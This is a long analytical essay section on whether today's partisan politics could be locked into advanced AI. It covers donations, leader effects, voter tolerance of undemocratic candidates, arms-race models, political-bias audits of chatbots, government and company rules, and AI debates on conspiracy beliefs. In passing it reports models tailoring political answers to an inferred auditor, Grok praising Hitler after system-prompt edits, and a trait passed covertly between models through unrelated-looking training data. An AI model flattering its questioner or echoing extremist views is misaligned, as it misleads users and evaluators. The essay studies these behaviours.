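Among prominent people in AI, the most powerful may be the least like the public. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) compared prominent figures' hopes and fears about AI with those of a sample of Americans. Younger figures came closest to the public's views, followed by academics and people who were not billionaires. Those who worked outside Silicon Valley were also relatively close, and the oldest were furthest away. The study covered only opinions about AI, so it provides little evidence about whether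 AI leaders share the country's partisan hatreds.

All three studies suggest that the deciders would resemble a narrow elite more than the public, at least in their opinions about policy and AI. That lowers C if the elite's opinions have little to do with the surrounding politics, but not if the elite shares the public's partisan hostility. None of the studies measured whether it does.

### Where AI companies' money goes

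Political donations are public and show which parties AI company employees fund. *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*, a report in the conservative Western Journal, uses federal records for April to June 2026. In that period, employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI gave $2.02 million to Democrats and $274,000 to Republicans, so Democrats received 88 per cent of the money given to the two parties.

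Much of the total comes from two gifts to a group supporting Alex Bores, a Democratic congressional candidate in New York who had written a state law on AI safety. An Anthropic researcher gave $500,000 and someone at OpenAI gave $200,000. If the report counted both gifts as Democratic, the Democrats' share without them would still be 83 per cent. But the records for Google and Meta cover all employees, most of whom do not work on AI.

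Donors are also a small and unusual part of the staff. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Anthropic employees had donated more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. The average donor gave over $12,500, which implies only about 70 donors. A third of the money went to Bores and to Scott Wiener, who had led a similar law through California's legislature. These donations may reflect the donors' views on AI more than their general politics. Anthropic's employee-funded political committee gave slightly more to Republicans than to Democrats.

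Company leaders do not always agree with their staff. Gold reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to a group that supports Trump. That is about twelve times what employees of all five companies gave to Democrats in those three months. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, report that Brockman also opposed Bores, whom the biggest donors among OpenAI's employees were backing. They found much closer agreement between leaders and staff at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, gave $1 million to a group that favours AI safeguards.

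If AI replaces a company's engineers, its leaders' politics could matter far more than its staff's. The donations show that some leaders, on both sides, take a full part in today's partisan politics. But an executive may give to a president's supporters simply to protect his business, so the donations do not show that these leaders would write party loyalties into lasting values.

### How much one leader can change

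Differences among leaders matter only if individuals can change what their countries or companies do. This is hard to test because leaders often lose office when things go badly, so a change of leader and a change in results may have the same cause. To avoid this problem, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) examined 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from accidents or natural causes, because the timing of such deaths should have little to do with the economy. The paper compared their countries' economic growth in the years just before and after the deaths.

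Growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make an economy about 16 per cent larger than it would be under an average leader.

Jones and Olken found that the effect was strongest under autocrats, particularly where no political parties or legislature restrained them, and found no clear effect in democracies. After President Samora Machel of Mozambique died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor from the same party, Joaquim Chissano, moved the country further from central planning and towards markets. But the Cold War was also ending, so it is unclear from this one case how much of the change was due to Chissano.

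These results support the view that the characters of a few people will decide the outcome, but only if nobody can restrain those people. They apply more readily to Xi than to an American president, unless AI weakens Congress and the courts. They also concern economic growth, which a leader may affect through competence alone, so they cannot show whether rulers impose their deepest values, let alone whether those values came from the politics around them.

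The evidence on whether company heads shape company policy is mixed. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed executives who moved between large American companies and found that many took their habits of investment and borrowing with them. But a company might hire an executive because it already plans to change direction. In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce therefore looked at chief executives who left for reasons such as death or illness, and found that company policies varied no more than usual after those departures.

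Shareholders can dismiss ordinary chief executives, but some AI leaders are harder to remove. Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, which makes him more like the autocrats Jones and Olken studied than the typical executive in either of these studies.

### How voters help decide who gains control

Political culture can affect which values are locked in even if nobody who chooses them shares the public's values, because voters who fear the other party may help a leader take control by breaking the rules.

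Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested how far voters tolerate undemocratic candidates in *Democracy in America?* (2020). In 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates for state office. The candidates differed in party, policies and personal background, and some also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in areas that supported their opponents. Because the researchers assigned all these attributes at random, they could measure how many votes candidates lost by taking each undemocratic position.

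Graham and Svolik found that candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 per cent of their vote share on average. The loss fell to 3.5 per cent when they considered only the combinations of party and policy that are common in real elections. The larger loss would defeat a candidate who could otherwise expect 55 per cent of the vote, but the smaller one would not. Only about 13 per cent of respondents would vote for the other party if their own party's candidate were undemocratic.

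Supporters of both parties excused their own side, and people with strong loyalties or extreme policy views were the least willing to punish it. Moderates did most of the punishing. A polarized country has fewer moderates, and the wider gap between its candidates means voters have to give up more to defend democratic rules.

Voters risk nothing when they choose between imaginary candidates, but a real election in Montana produced similar results. On the evening before a special congressional election in May 2017, Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate and eventual winner, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare those votes with the ones cast the next day. They found that he lost support in politically moderate areas but not in strongly Republican ones.

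Svolik and colleagues ran similar experiments in seven European countries (*In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right*, 2023). Many voters there also accepted undemocratic conduct from candidates they otherwise liked. Supporters of the illiberal right were the most tolerant, whereas in the United States tolerance was more evenly spread.

It is less clear that hatred of opponents causes this tolerance. In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not* (2023), David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood used experiments to make Americans feel warmer or colder towards the other party, and found no detectable effect on support for democratic norms. A few minutes' treatment may be too weak to undo years of hostility. But Graham and Svolik's results could arise without hatred, because a voter who merely cares a great deal about abortion or taxes has the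 same reason to forgive her own side. If policy disagreement is the cause, calmer feelings between the parties might do little to keep a would-be autocrat away from advanced AI.

Graham and Svolik's findings support only an effect on process, and they concern elected officials. Voters cannot vote out the head of an AI company, though they could still influence that person indirectly through the legislators and regulators they elect.

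### Whether AI policy has become partisan

A country whose parties agreed about AI could regulate it even if they disagreed about everything else. Most polls suggest that American voters have similar views on AI. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life, but views on regulation differ*, the Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI. But about 54 per cent of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. Part of that gap may reflect which party held the White House.

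In daily polling described in *Support for AI Development* (2024), Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support around the 2024 election. The study warned that AI could become as politicized as climate science, though its explanations for the shift are speculative.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China, to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or to companies, and worked at the national or the international level. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Preferences did not differ between respondents on the left and the right, but that result pools all seven countries, so it could hide a split between American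 parties.

These Americans were among the strongest supporters of safety over innovation, and they preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies. Lundgren and Tallberg, however, describe the US government's approach as market-led and focused on innovation. People with high education, high incomes and senior jobs put somewhat less weight on safety than others did but supported government authority more, so present policy on this issue does not closely match the views of either the public or the broader elite.

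The sharpest conflict over AI policy is between companies. OpenAI wants only federal regulation, while Anthropic wants stricter rules and supports state laws. Two networks of political groups, one linked to each company, had spent more than $37 million on the 2026 congressional races by June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Both networks back candidates from both parties, and many of their advertisements never mention AI. One praised a Republican in Utah for her loyalty to Trump, while another praised a Democrat in Oregon for standing up to drug companies. In Montana, a candidate lost a Republican primary by 30 points after one of the groups spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent.

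This spending gives both networks a reason to keep AI from becoming a party issue, since each wants allies in both parties. The networks also use existing party loyalties to elect candidates whose views on AI they favor, though voters may not know those views. Partisan feeling could therefore affect who regulates AI even if Republicans and Democrats have similar opinions about it.

There are signs the issue could still divide the parties. Gold reports that in 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that suited it. Many voters who know little about AI could come to support or oppose safety rules because of who else supports them. In the second imaginary country, that could happen within a single election campaign.

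### Rivalry and haste

Hostility can also make leaders rush. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team can improve its chance of building powerful AI first by taking fewer precautions. In the model, greater enmity, meaning a stronger dislike of another team winning, can increase the danger of disaster.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. Two equally capable rivals are each building advanced AI. If both are careful, each has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, and the winner's AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If only one rushes, it has a 60 per cent chance of finishing first, but its AI has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If both rush, each again has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, but the winner's AI has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

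Each leader values a safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe victory by the rival at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If both sides are careful, the expected value for each is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 × (1 − e).

For a side that rushes alone, it is

0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 × (1 − e).

The second is larger when e is above about 0.63.

| Enmity | Both careful | This side rushes alone | Only the rival rushes | Both rush |
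|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

At low enmity, each side does better by being careful, whatever the other does, but at high enmity each does better by rushing, so both rush and end up with 0.47 instead of 0.52. The risk of disaster triples, even though the leaders in the two rows might want the same things for the world and differ only in how much they fear their rival. A governing party in the second imaginary country that expects to lose everything at the next election could be in the same position, and might rush to secure control of AI before the vote.

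Some of this reasoning appears in relations between the United States and China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when the two presidents agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September, Trump was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, but that they should have no illusions about their differences. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's government objected.

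Both governments are willing to share warnings about AI, which requires them to give up little, but not the technology or authority over it. Their citizens do not press them to go much further. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Chinese respondents preferred national rules for AI to international ones and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries preferred international rules. This is one of the few points on which the likely decision-makers resemble their publics. The resemblance does not show that public opinion caused the policy, because people in a leading AI power may see the same advantage in keeping control that their leaders do.

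The present cooperation also depends on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The US Constitution requires Trump to leave office by January 2029, and his successor may face the same rivalry without being friends with Xi.

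## Whether political values enter AI systems

AI systems, like presidents and company heads, could carry today's political values into the future. AI systems learn from what people have written and from how people judge their answers, and companies and governments set rules for how these systems should treat political questions. If the AI that advises decision-makers or enforces their choices still followed the political values of the 2020s, those values could outlast everyone who introduced them.

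### Five ways in

Chatbots run on large language models, which developers first train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Any slant in that writing can carry over to the model. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found that models described critics of the West relatively favourably in Russian, and supporters of equality, minority rights and environmental protection relatively favourably in English, French and Spanish. Largely the same models answered in every language, so their training text probably explains part of the difference.

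Political values can also enter through human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like the ones these raters prefer. Raters who favour more immigration, for example, may prefer answers that favour it too. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), the leading explanation for models' left-leaning scores on political tests is that raters hold Western liberal values. Most companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to check this.

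Developers can also write down principles and train a model to follow them. Anthropic trains its model Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution, and Claude helps by writing training material based on the document and ranking possible answers. Governments can make some political content a condition of doing business, as China does by requiring chatbots to uphold official values. An owner can also change a model's politics without new training by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI did this to its chatbot, Grok, and changed its politics within days.

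### How models describe political figures

Buyl and colleagues studied the political leanings of 19 models without asking for their opinions. They had each model describe 3,991 political figures from recent history, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positive the writer probably felt about the person. They also labelled the figures by what they supported or opposed, such as the European Union or free markets, and compared the average ratings.

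Models made in the United States and questioned in English were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models questioned in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison combines the effects of language, training text, company policy and law, and the researchers did not try to separate them.

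Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while an early version of Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. This doesn't fit the paper's title well, because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic donate mostly to Democrats. Among American companies at least, employees' politics seem to predict a model's politics only weakly.

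### Why political tests disagree

Most other researchers have given models questionnaires written for people. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put three sets of political questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of the questions came from Pew surveys, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. All six models leaned left on all three sets. Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated the 500 Pew questions that most divided the parties, adding a sentence in which the questioner claimed a political identity.

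| Questioner | Share of answers closer to Democrats' (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| "Progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| No identity given | 70–77% |
| "Conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

The models gave almost the same answers to a questioner who claimed to be a university researcher as to one who gave no identity. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models take the tester for a left-leaning academic and adapt their answers to suit. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, and answers that already lean left have less room to move further left. But a fixed ideology cannot easily explain why the same model's answers shift from one political side to the other when only the questioner changes.

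The questionnaires also have faults. Debevc and colleagues gave eight openly available models 300 versions of the Political Compass, an online test from 2001, varying the language, wording and order of the options. Most models had left-libertarian scores on average, but the scores depended heavily on these details and also changed when a model had to explain itself before choosing. Only 18 of the 62 statements count towards the economic score, so each has a large effect on it. Random answers average out at the centre of the compass, so a weak model can look politically moderate.

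Users rarely give chatbots multiple-choice tests, so OpenAI and Anthropic have designed tests closer to normal use. In October 2025 OpenAI reported results from about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some worded neutrally and others in the voice of an angry liberal or conservative. GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less bias than earlier models, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed any bias. In November Anthropic published a test of 1,350 pairs of requests, each asking for the same task from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a policy. A pair counted as even-handed if the model answered both requests equally willingly and thoroughly. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95 per cent of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97, Grok 4 on 96, GPT-5 on 89 and Meta's Llama 4 on 66.

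Both companies designed and graded their own tests, and both have a commercial reason to look neutral. A Washington Post analysis of newer models had very different results, according to *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. On about 29 sensitive issues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments almost every time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a left-leaning view 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent of the time, and never gave only a right-leaning view. These figures are second-hand and hard to judge without the newspaper's questions and scoring.

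The results could still all be correct. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and lean left when someone asks it a plain question. It can also lean left with a stranger and right with a declared Republican. This last possibility may matter most for the two imaginary countries, because an AI that adapts to whoever is asking would repeat much of what each country's decision-makers already thought. It would not push the bitter country and the calm one towards the same values.

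### Rules that governments write

Since August 2023, China has required anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public on the mainland to uphold the "core socialist values". These are twelve official values, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law, as the Communist Party interprets them. The rules, called the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, also ban output that urges the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

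A technical standard published in 2024 turned these duties into tests. A provider needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those that testers ask. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them. A company therefore can't comply just by making its model avoid politics.

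The United States regulates only what its government buys. President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles for language models. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply them. "Truth-seeking" means models should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means they should be nonpartisan, and developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This exception means the rule mainly targets hidden slant.

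The guidance requires agencies to ask sellers for a usage policy, documentation and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for a seller's own bias tests and for details of any changes it made to satisfy a foreign government. Hickok (2026) objects that this lets companies evaluate themselves and leaves existing contracts with little scrutiny. The guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

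Neutrality turned out to be hard to write into a contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, proposed a clause that listed diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma" that AI must not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Singling out one side's ideas as dogma is a political position, and a later administration could use the same clause against a different idea. Buyl and colleagues warn that neutrality rules in general are open to abuse, because what people consider neutral depends on their culture and politics.

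The wording changed several times within the year. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that a June draft made the duty stricter. Large technology companies objected. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that the final version, mandatory from 19 October, dropped most of the language about unbiased AI but kept the government's right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content". That same month, the Pentagon instead put both principles into its own model contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written complaint about a model's answer.

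It is unclear how much these American rules have changed any model. A company could sell the government a special version of its model, but adjusting the version it sells to everyone might be cheaper. China's rules cover every service open to the public, so they reach much further, and no election will replace the party that wrote them.

### Rules that companies write

In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to treat politics much as a judge, a mediator or a civil servant would. Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum, use neutral terms, make the best case for most views on request, and normally keep any opinions on questions such as abortion to itself. Businesses can change some of these defaults, for example for an app for practising debates.

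OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised several times in 2025, sets similar rules. OpenAI tells its models not to pursue their own agenda and to describe the main positions on contested questions fairly, without presenting established facts as opinions.

Neither company endorses a party or an official doctrine, which is the clearest difference from China's rules. But even-handedness is also a political value, and its effect depends on which questions people consider contested. An American model that followed these rules in 1850 might have made the best case for slavery to anyone who asked and declined to say whether slavery was wrong. If a government locked in even-handedness between today's parties, it could also preserve today's idea of which opinions are respectable.

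Anthropic's constitution also forbids Claude from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. If the rule held, it would limit what decision-makers could do with Claude, whatever their politics. Anthropic expects parts of the document to look wrong in hindsight and plans to keep revising it. That makes mistakes less likely to be locked in, but it also means the company could one day remove the rule against seizing power.

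### What happened to Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often raised, in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and started publishing Grok's system prompts. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk publicly called the answer false and said he was working on it.

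In early July xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts, removed the instruction and apologized. It blamed an update that was live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts on X, Musk's social network. The next version, Grok 4, came out that week. When people asked for its view on a divisive subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts, until xAI changed its instructions again.

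The case shows that an owner can change a widely used model in days without asking anyone outside his company. It also shows that xAI predicted the result poorly, since there is no sign that anyone there wanted Grok to praise Hitler. Four months later, Grok 4 scored near the top of Anthropic's test of even-handedness. The test detected no lasting effect from the July upheaval, though it could miss many kinds of slant.

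### From one model to the next

Developers release new models every few months, so how quickly a political slant fades depends on how much of it each model inherits from the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model appears every six months. If each keeps half of the previous model's slant, about one part in a million of the original would remain after ten years, or twenty models. If each keeps 95 per cent, 36 per cent would remain.

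New models learn partly from text that older ones wrote, as the spread of the Sydney character showed. Sahoo expects this to favour the languages and social groups that already dominate the training data, an effect he argues for but has not measured. Owners could also deliberately use older models to rewrite the training data for new ones. In June 2025 Musk announced that an upcoming version of Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", and that xAI would then retrain on the result.

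One model can pass a trait to another through training text that seems unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists became fond of owls too. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built from different base models, so it is more likely to occur within one company's line of models than across the industry. A fondness for owls is also much simpler than a political outlook, so the result may not extend to political values.

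*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that models will become harder to steer as they grow more capable, and that they will pass their settled traits on to their successors. Nobody has yet confirmed either prediction, and the political tests are weak evidence against the first. Debevc and colleagues found that larger models took on political roles more distinctly when told to, and in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment two models built for extended reasoning shifted furthest towards the conservative questioner. But retraining a model to change its underlying values may still be hard even if a sentence in the prompt easily changes its answers.

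Government rules may last longer than any slant a model inherits from its predecessors. If every new Chinese model has to pass a test on core socialist values, each release will have the full slant for as long as the government keeps the rule, even if models inherit nothing.

### Feedback between models and users

Values could also persist through a feedback loop between people and models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how such a loop can make a whole population sure of something false. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot her opinion. Its developer trains the next version on her conversations and thousands like them, and the new version repeats the opinion to her. She takes this as independent support, although part of it came from her, and grows more confident. The developer then trains on her new conversations too.

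In their mathematical model, one AI talks to n people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Let a be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and b the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group settles on a wrong answer whenever

n × a × b > 1,

even though everyone keeps receiving fresh evidence. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

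Whether millions of users make the condition easy to meet depends on how the AI combines what they tell it. If it averages their beliefs instead of treating each one as additional evidence, a falls to 1/n and the left side of the formula becomes b. The group then goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group. Their model also assumes a correct answer, which many political disputes lack.

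They then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played members of the public and another copy played a trusted expert who knew only what the others believed. The simulated people repeatedly consulted the expert about four topics from an online debating forum, including the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending. On every topic, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one of them, the legacy of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they started in two opposing camps and all ended up with the same extreme view. Unlike real people, the simulated ones could not learn from events or from each other.

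In the third part of the study, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real chats that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year, and measured how varied the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. Each of the three times a new version replaced an old one, the trend in the main measure turned downwards. When the researchers followed the most active users and adjusted for other influences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

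Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The data also cover only which ideas people wrote about, so they don't measure what people believed. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may have lost interest in discussing it there without changing her faith.

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, who work at Google DeepMind, examine a personal assistant that learns its user's values and then gently pulls her back towards them. Their results come entirely from equations and simulations. They assume that some set of values suits current conditions best, that this set keeps changing, and that people try to follow it. Let p be the strength of the assistant's pull and u the speed at which it updates its picture of the user. Compared with someone who has no assistant, the user lags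 behind by a factor of

1 + p/u.

She is twice as far behind if the pull (p) and the updating (u) are equally strong, and six times as far behind if the pull is five times as strong. Faster updating shrinks the gap.

Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, but a constant lag does not make values permanent. In the basic model, the user's values keep changing as fast as conditions do, only later. In an extended version, institutions also adjust to what people currently value, so slow-changing people slow the whole society, though they never stop it completely. If institutions follow people as readily as people follow conditions, society moves at half its underlying speed without assistants, at a third when p equals u, and at a seventh when p is five times u. Delay could still matter if lock-in came soon, because the deciders' values would be closer to today's, which would raise C.

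Another extension gives every assistant the same values, chosen by its developer. This makes different communities more alike even if their members hardly influence one another. If both imaginary countries relied on the same AI, the difference between them could therefore shrink, whereas separate systems built to each government's rules could preserve it. The simulation cannot show how strong either effect would be in real societies.

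Politics affects today's AI models, but developers retrain their systems often, and a new instruction can still reverse a change within days. An institution that wanted to fix its AI's values would have to deliberately give up the freedom to make such changes, by resetting the AI to an approved copy and refusing to retrain it. The political rules in force on that day would then remain, including any meant to last only two years.

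## Whether people revise their convictions when they reason with AI

By the time anyone locks in an AI's values, the people who choose them may have spent years discussing politics with AI. If those discussions weaken convictions, R will be lower, and researchers can already test part of this. Anna, the partisan who wants her opponents jailed because she thinks they stole an election, would no longer want that if she accepted that they hadn't. Many psychologists have doubted that evidence can persuade people like her. They think such beliefs satisfy a need for certainty, control or belonging, so people who hold them ignore contrary facts.

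### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans online to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to persuade them that the theory was false, and it answered their evidence in three rounds of conversation lasting about eight minutes in total. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model. Everyone rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation.

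Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27 per cent of those who had discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The researchers questioned the same people again after ten days and two months, and found no significant recovery in belief. The effect was about 10.6 points among people who believed there was fraud in the 2020 presidential election, the group that most resembles Anna.

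The exact figures may need small corrections. In 2026 the journal Science published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data, in which belief still fell by about 20 per cent among the 2,044 believers in the main analyses. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

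To find out why the conversations worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed one feature at a time in two further experiments with 2,193 American believers (*Just the Facts*, 2026).

| Experiment | What participants received | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| First | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Answers about half as long | 13.8 |
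| First | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Warning that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| First | Persuasion without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only removing facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so friendliness or apparent neutrality might still help a little. But a single message full of evidence worked almost as well as a conversation, which should not have happened if people held these beliefs entirely to meet needs other than accuracy.

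Anna might also distrust any AI that corrected her. When Costello and colleagues combined three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but those with fairly low trust still shifted by about 10.7 points. This is encouraging, though distrusting chatbots in general is milder than believing that a particular chatbot works for the enemy. Participants whose beliefs didn't change often complained of bias.

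AI can also weaken false beliefs that people have formed recently. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments run soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the experiments included 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about these events, and talking with the chatbot lowered belief by about seven points more than an unrelated chat did. A fact sheet had far less effect. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had discussed the first one with the chatbot had about half the odds of expecting a cover-up. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was inconclusive.

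Most of these beliefs concern events, but some are closely tied to hatred of a group. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested such beliefs with 1,224 participants in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The conversations reduced belief in the theories and also improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had initially viewed them unfavourably. Correcting facts can therefore reduce some hostility, as it would for Anna. An average improvement doesn't show how many participants were like Ben, who would look for another reason to hate the same people.

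### How much belief was left

Most participants in the 2024 study still believed their theory at the end. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told Science News, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, that the longings behind such beliefs remain. He compared a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves people hungry. If he is right, someone who gives up one theory may soon adopt another. The 2024 results are slight evidence against this, since belief in 15 other conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points on average among people who had discussed only their own.

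A decider could have thousands of conversations with AI, and their effects might add up. If each one cut a person's rating by a fifth, a rating of 80 would fall to 64 after one conversation and to 41, below the midpoint, after three. But this probably overstates the effect, because later conversations might bring little new evidence and the people who still believed would be the hardest to persuade. The experiments measured the effect of only one conversation, so we can't tell from them how far a long series would go.

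### Deliberation in groups

People usually decide together what their society should do. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained an AI to mediate such discussions. Group members wrote their opinions on a social or political question. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might accept, then revised them after the members criticized them. The 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer and less biased.

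Participants often changed their views and moved closer together when an AI worked on a common statement for them. Tessler and colleagues found no such reduction in division when people only shared their opinions. The AI's work may therefore matter more than exposure to the other side. But people can agree on a statement without feeling goodwill toward each other, and two groups that each reach agreement could still end up far apart.

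An event without an AI mediator produced a larger change in feelings. America in One Room brought together 523 registered voters from 47 states for a long weekend to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy, with trained, neutral moderators and norms of mutual respect (Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues, *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*). Another 844 people answered the same questions without taking part. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the participants' opinions on policy became much less polarized and their dislike of the other party fell substantially.

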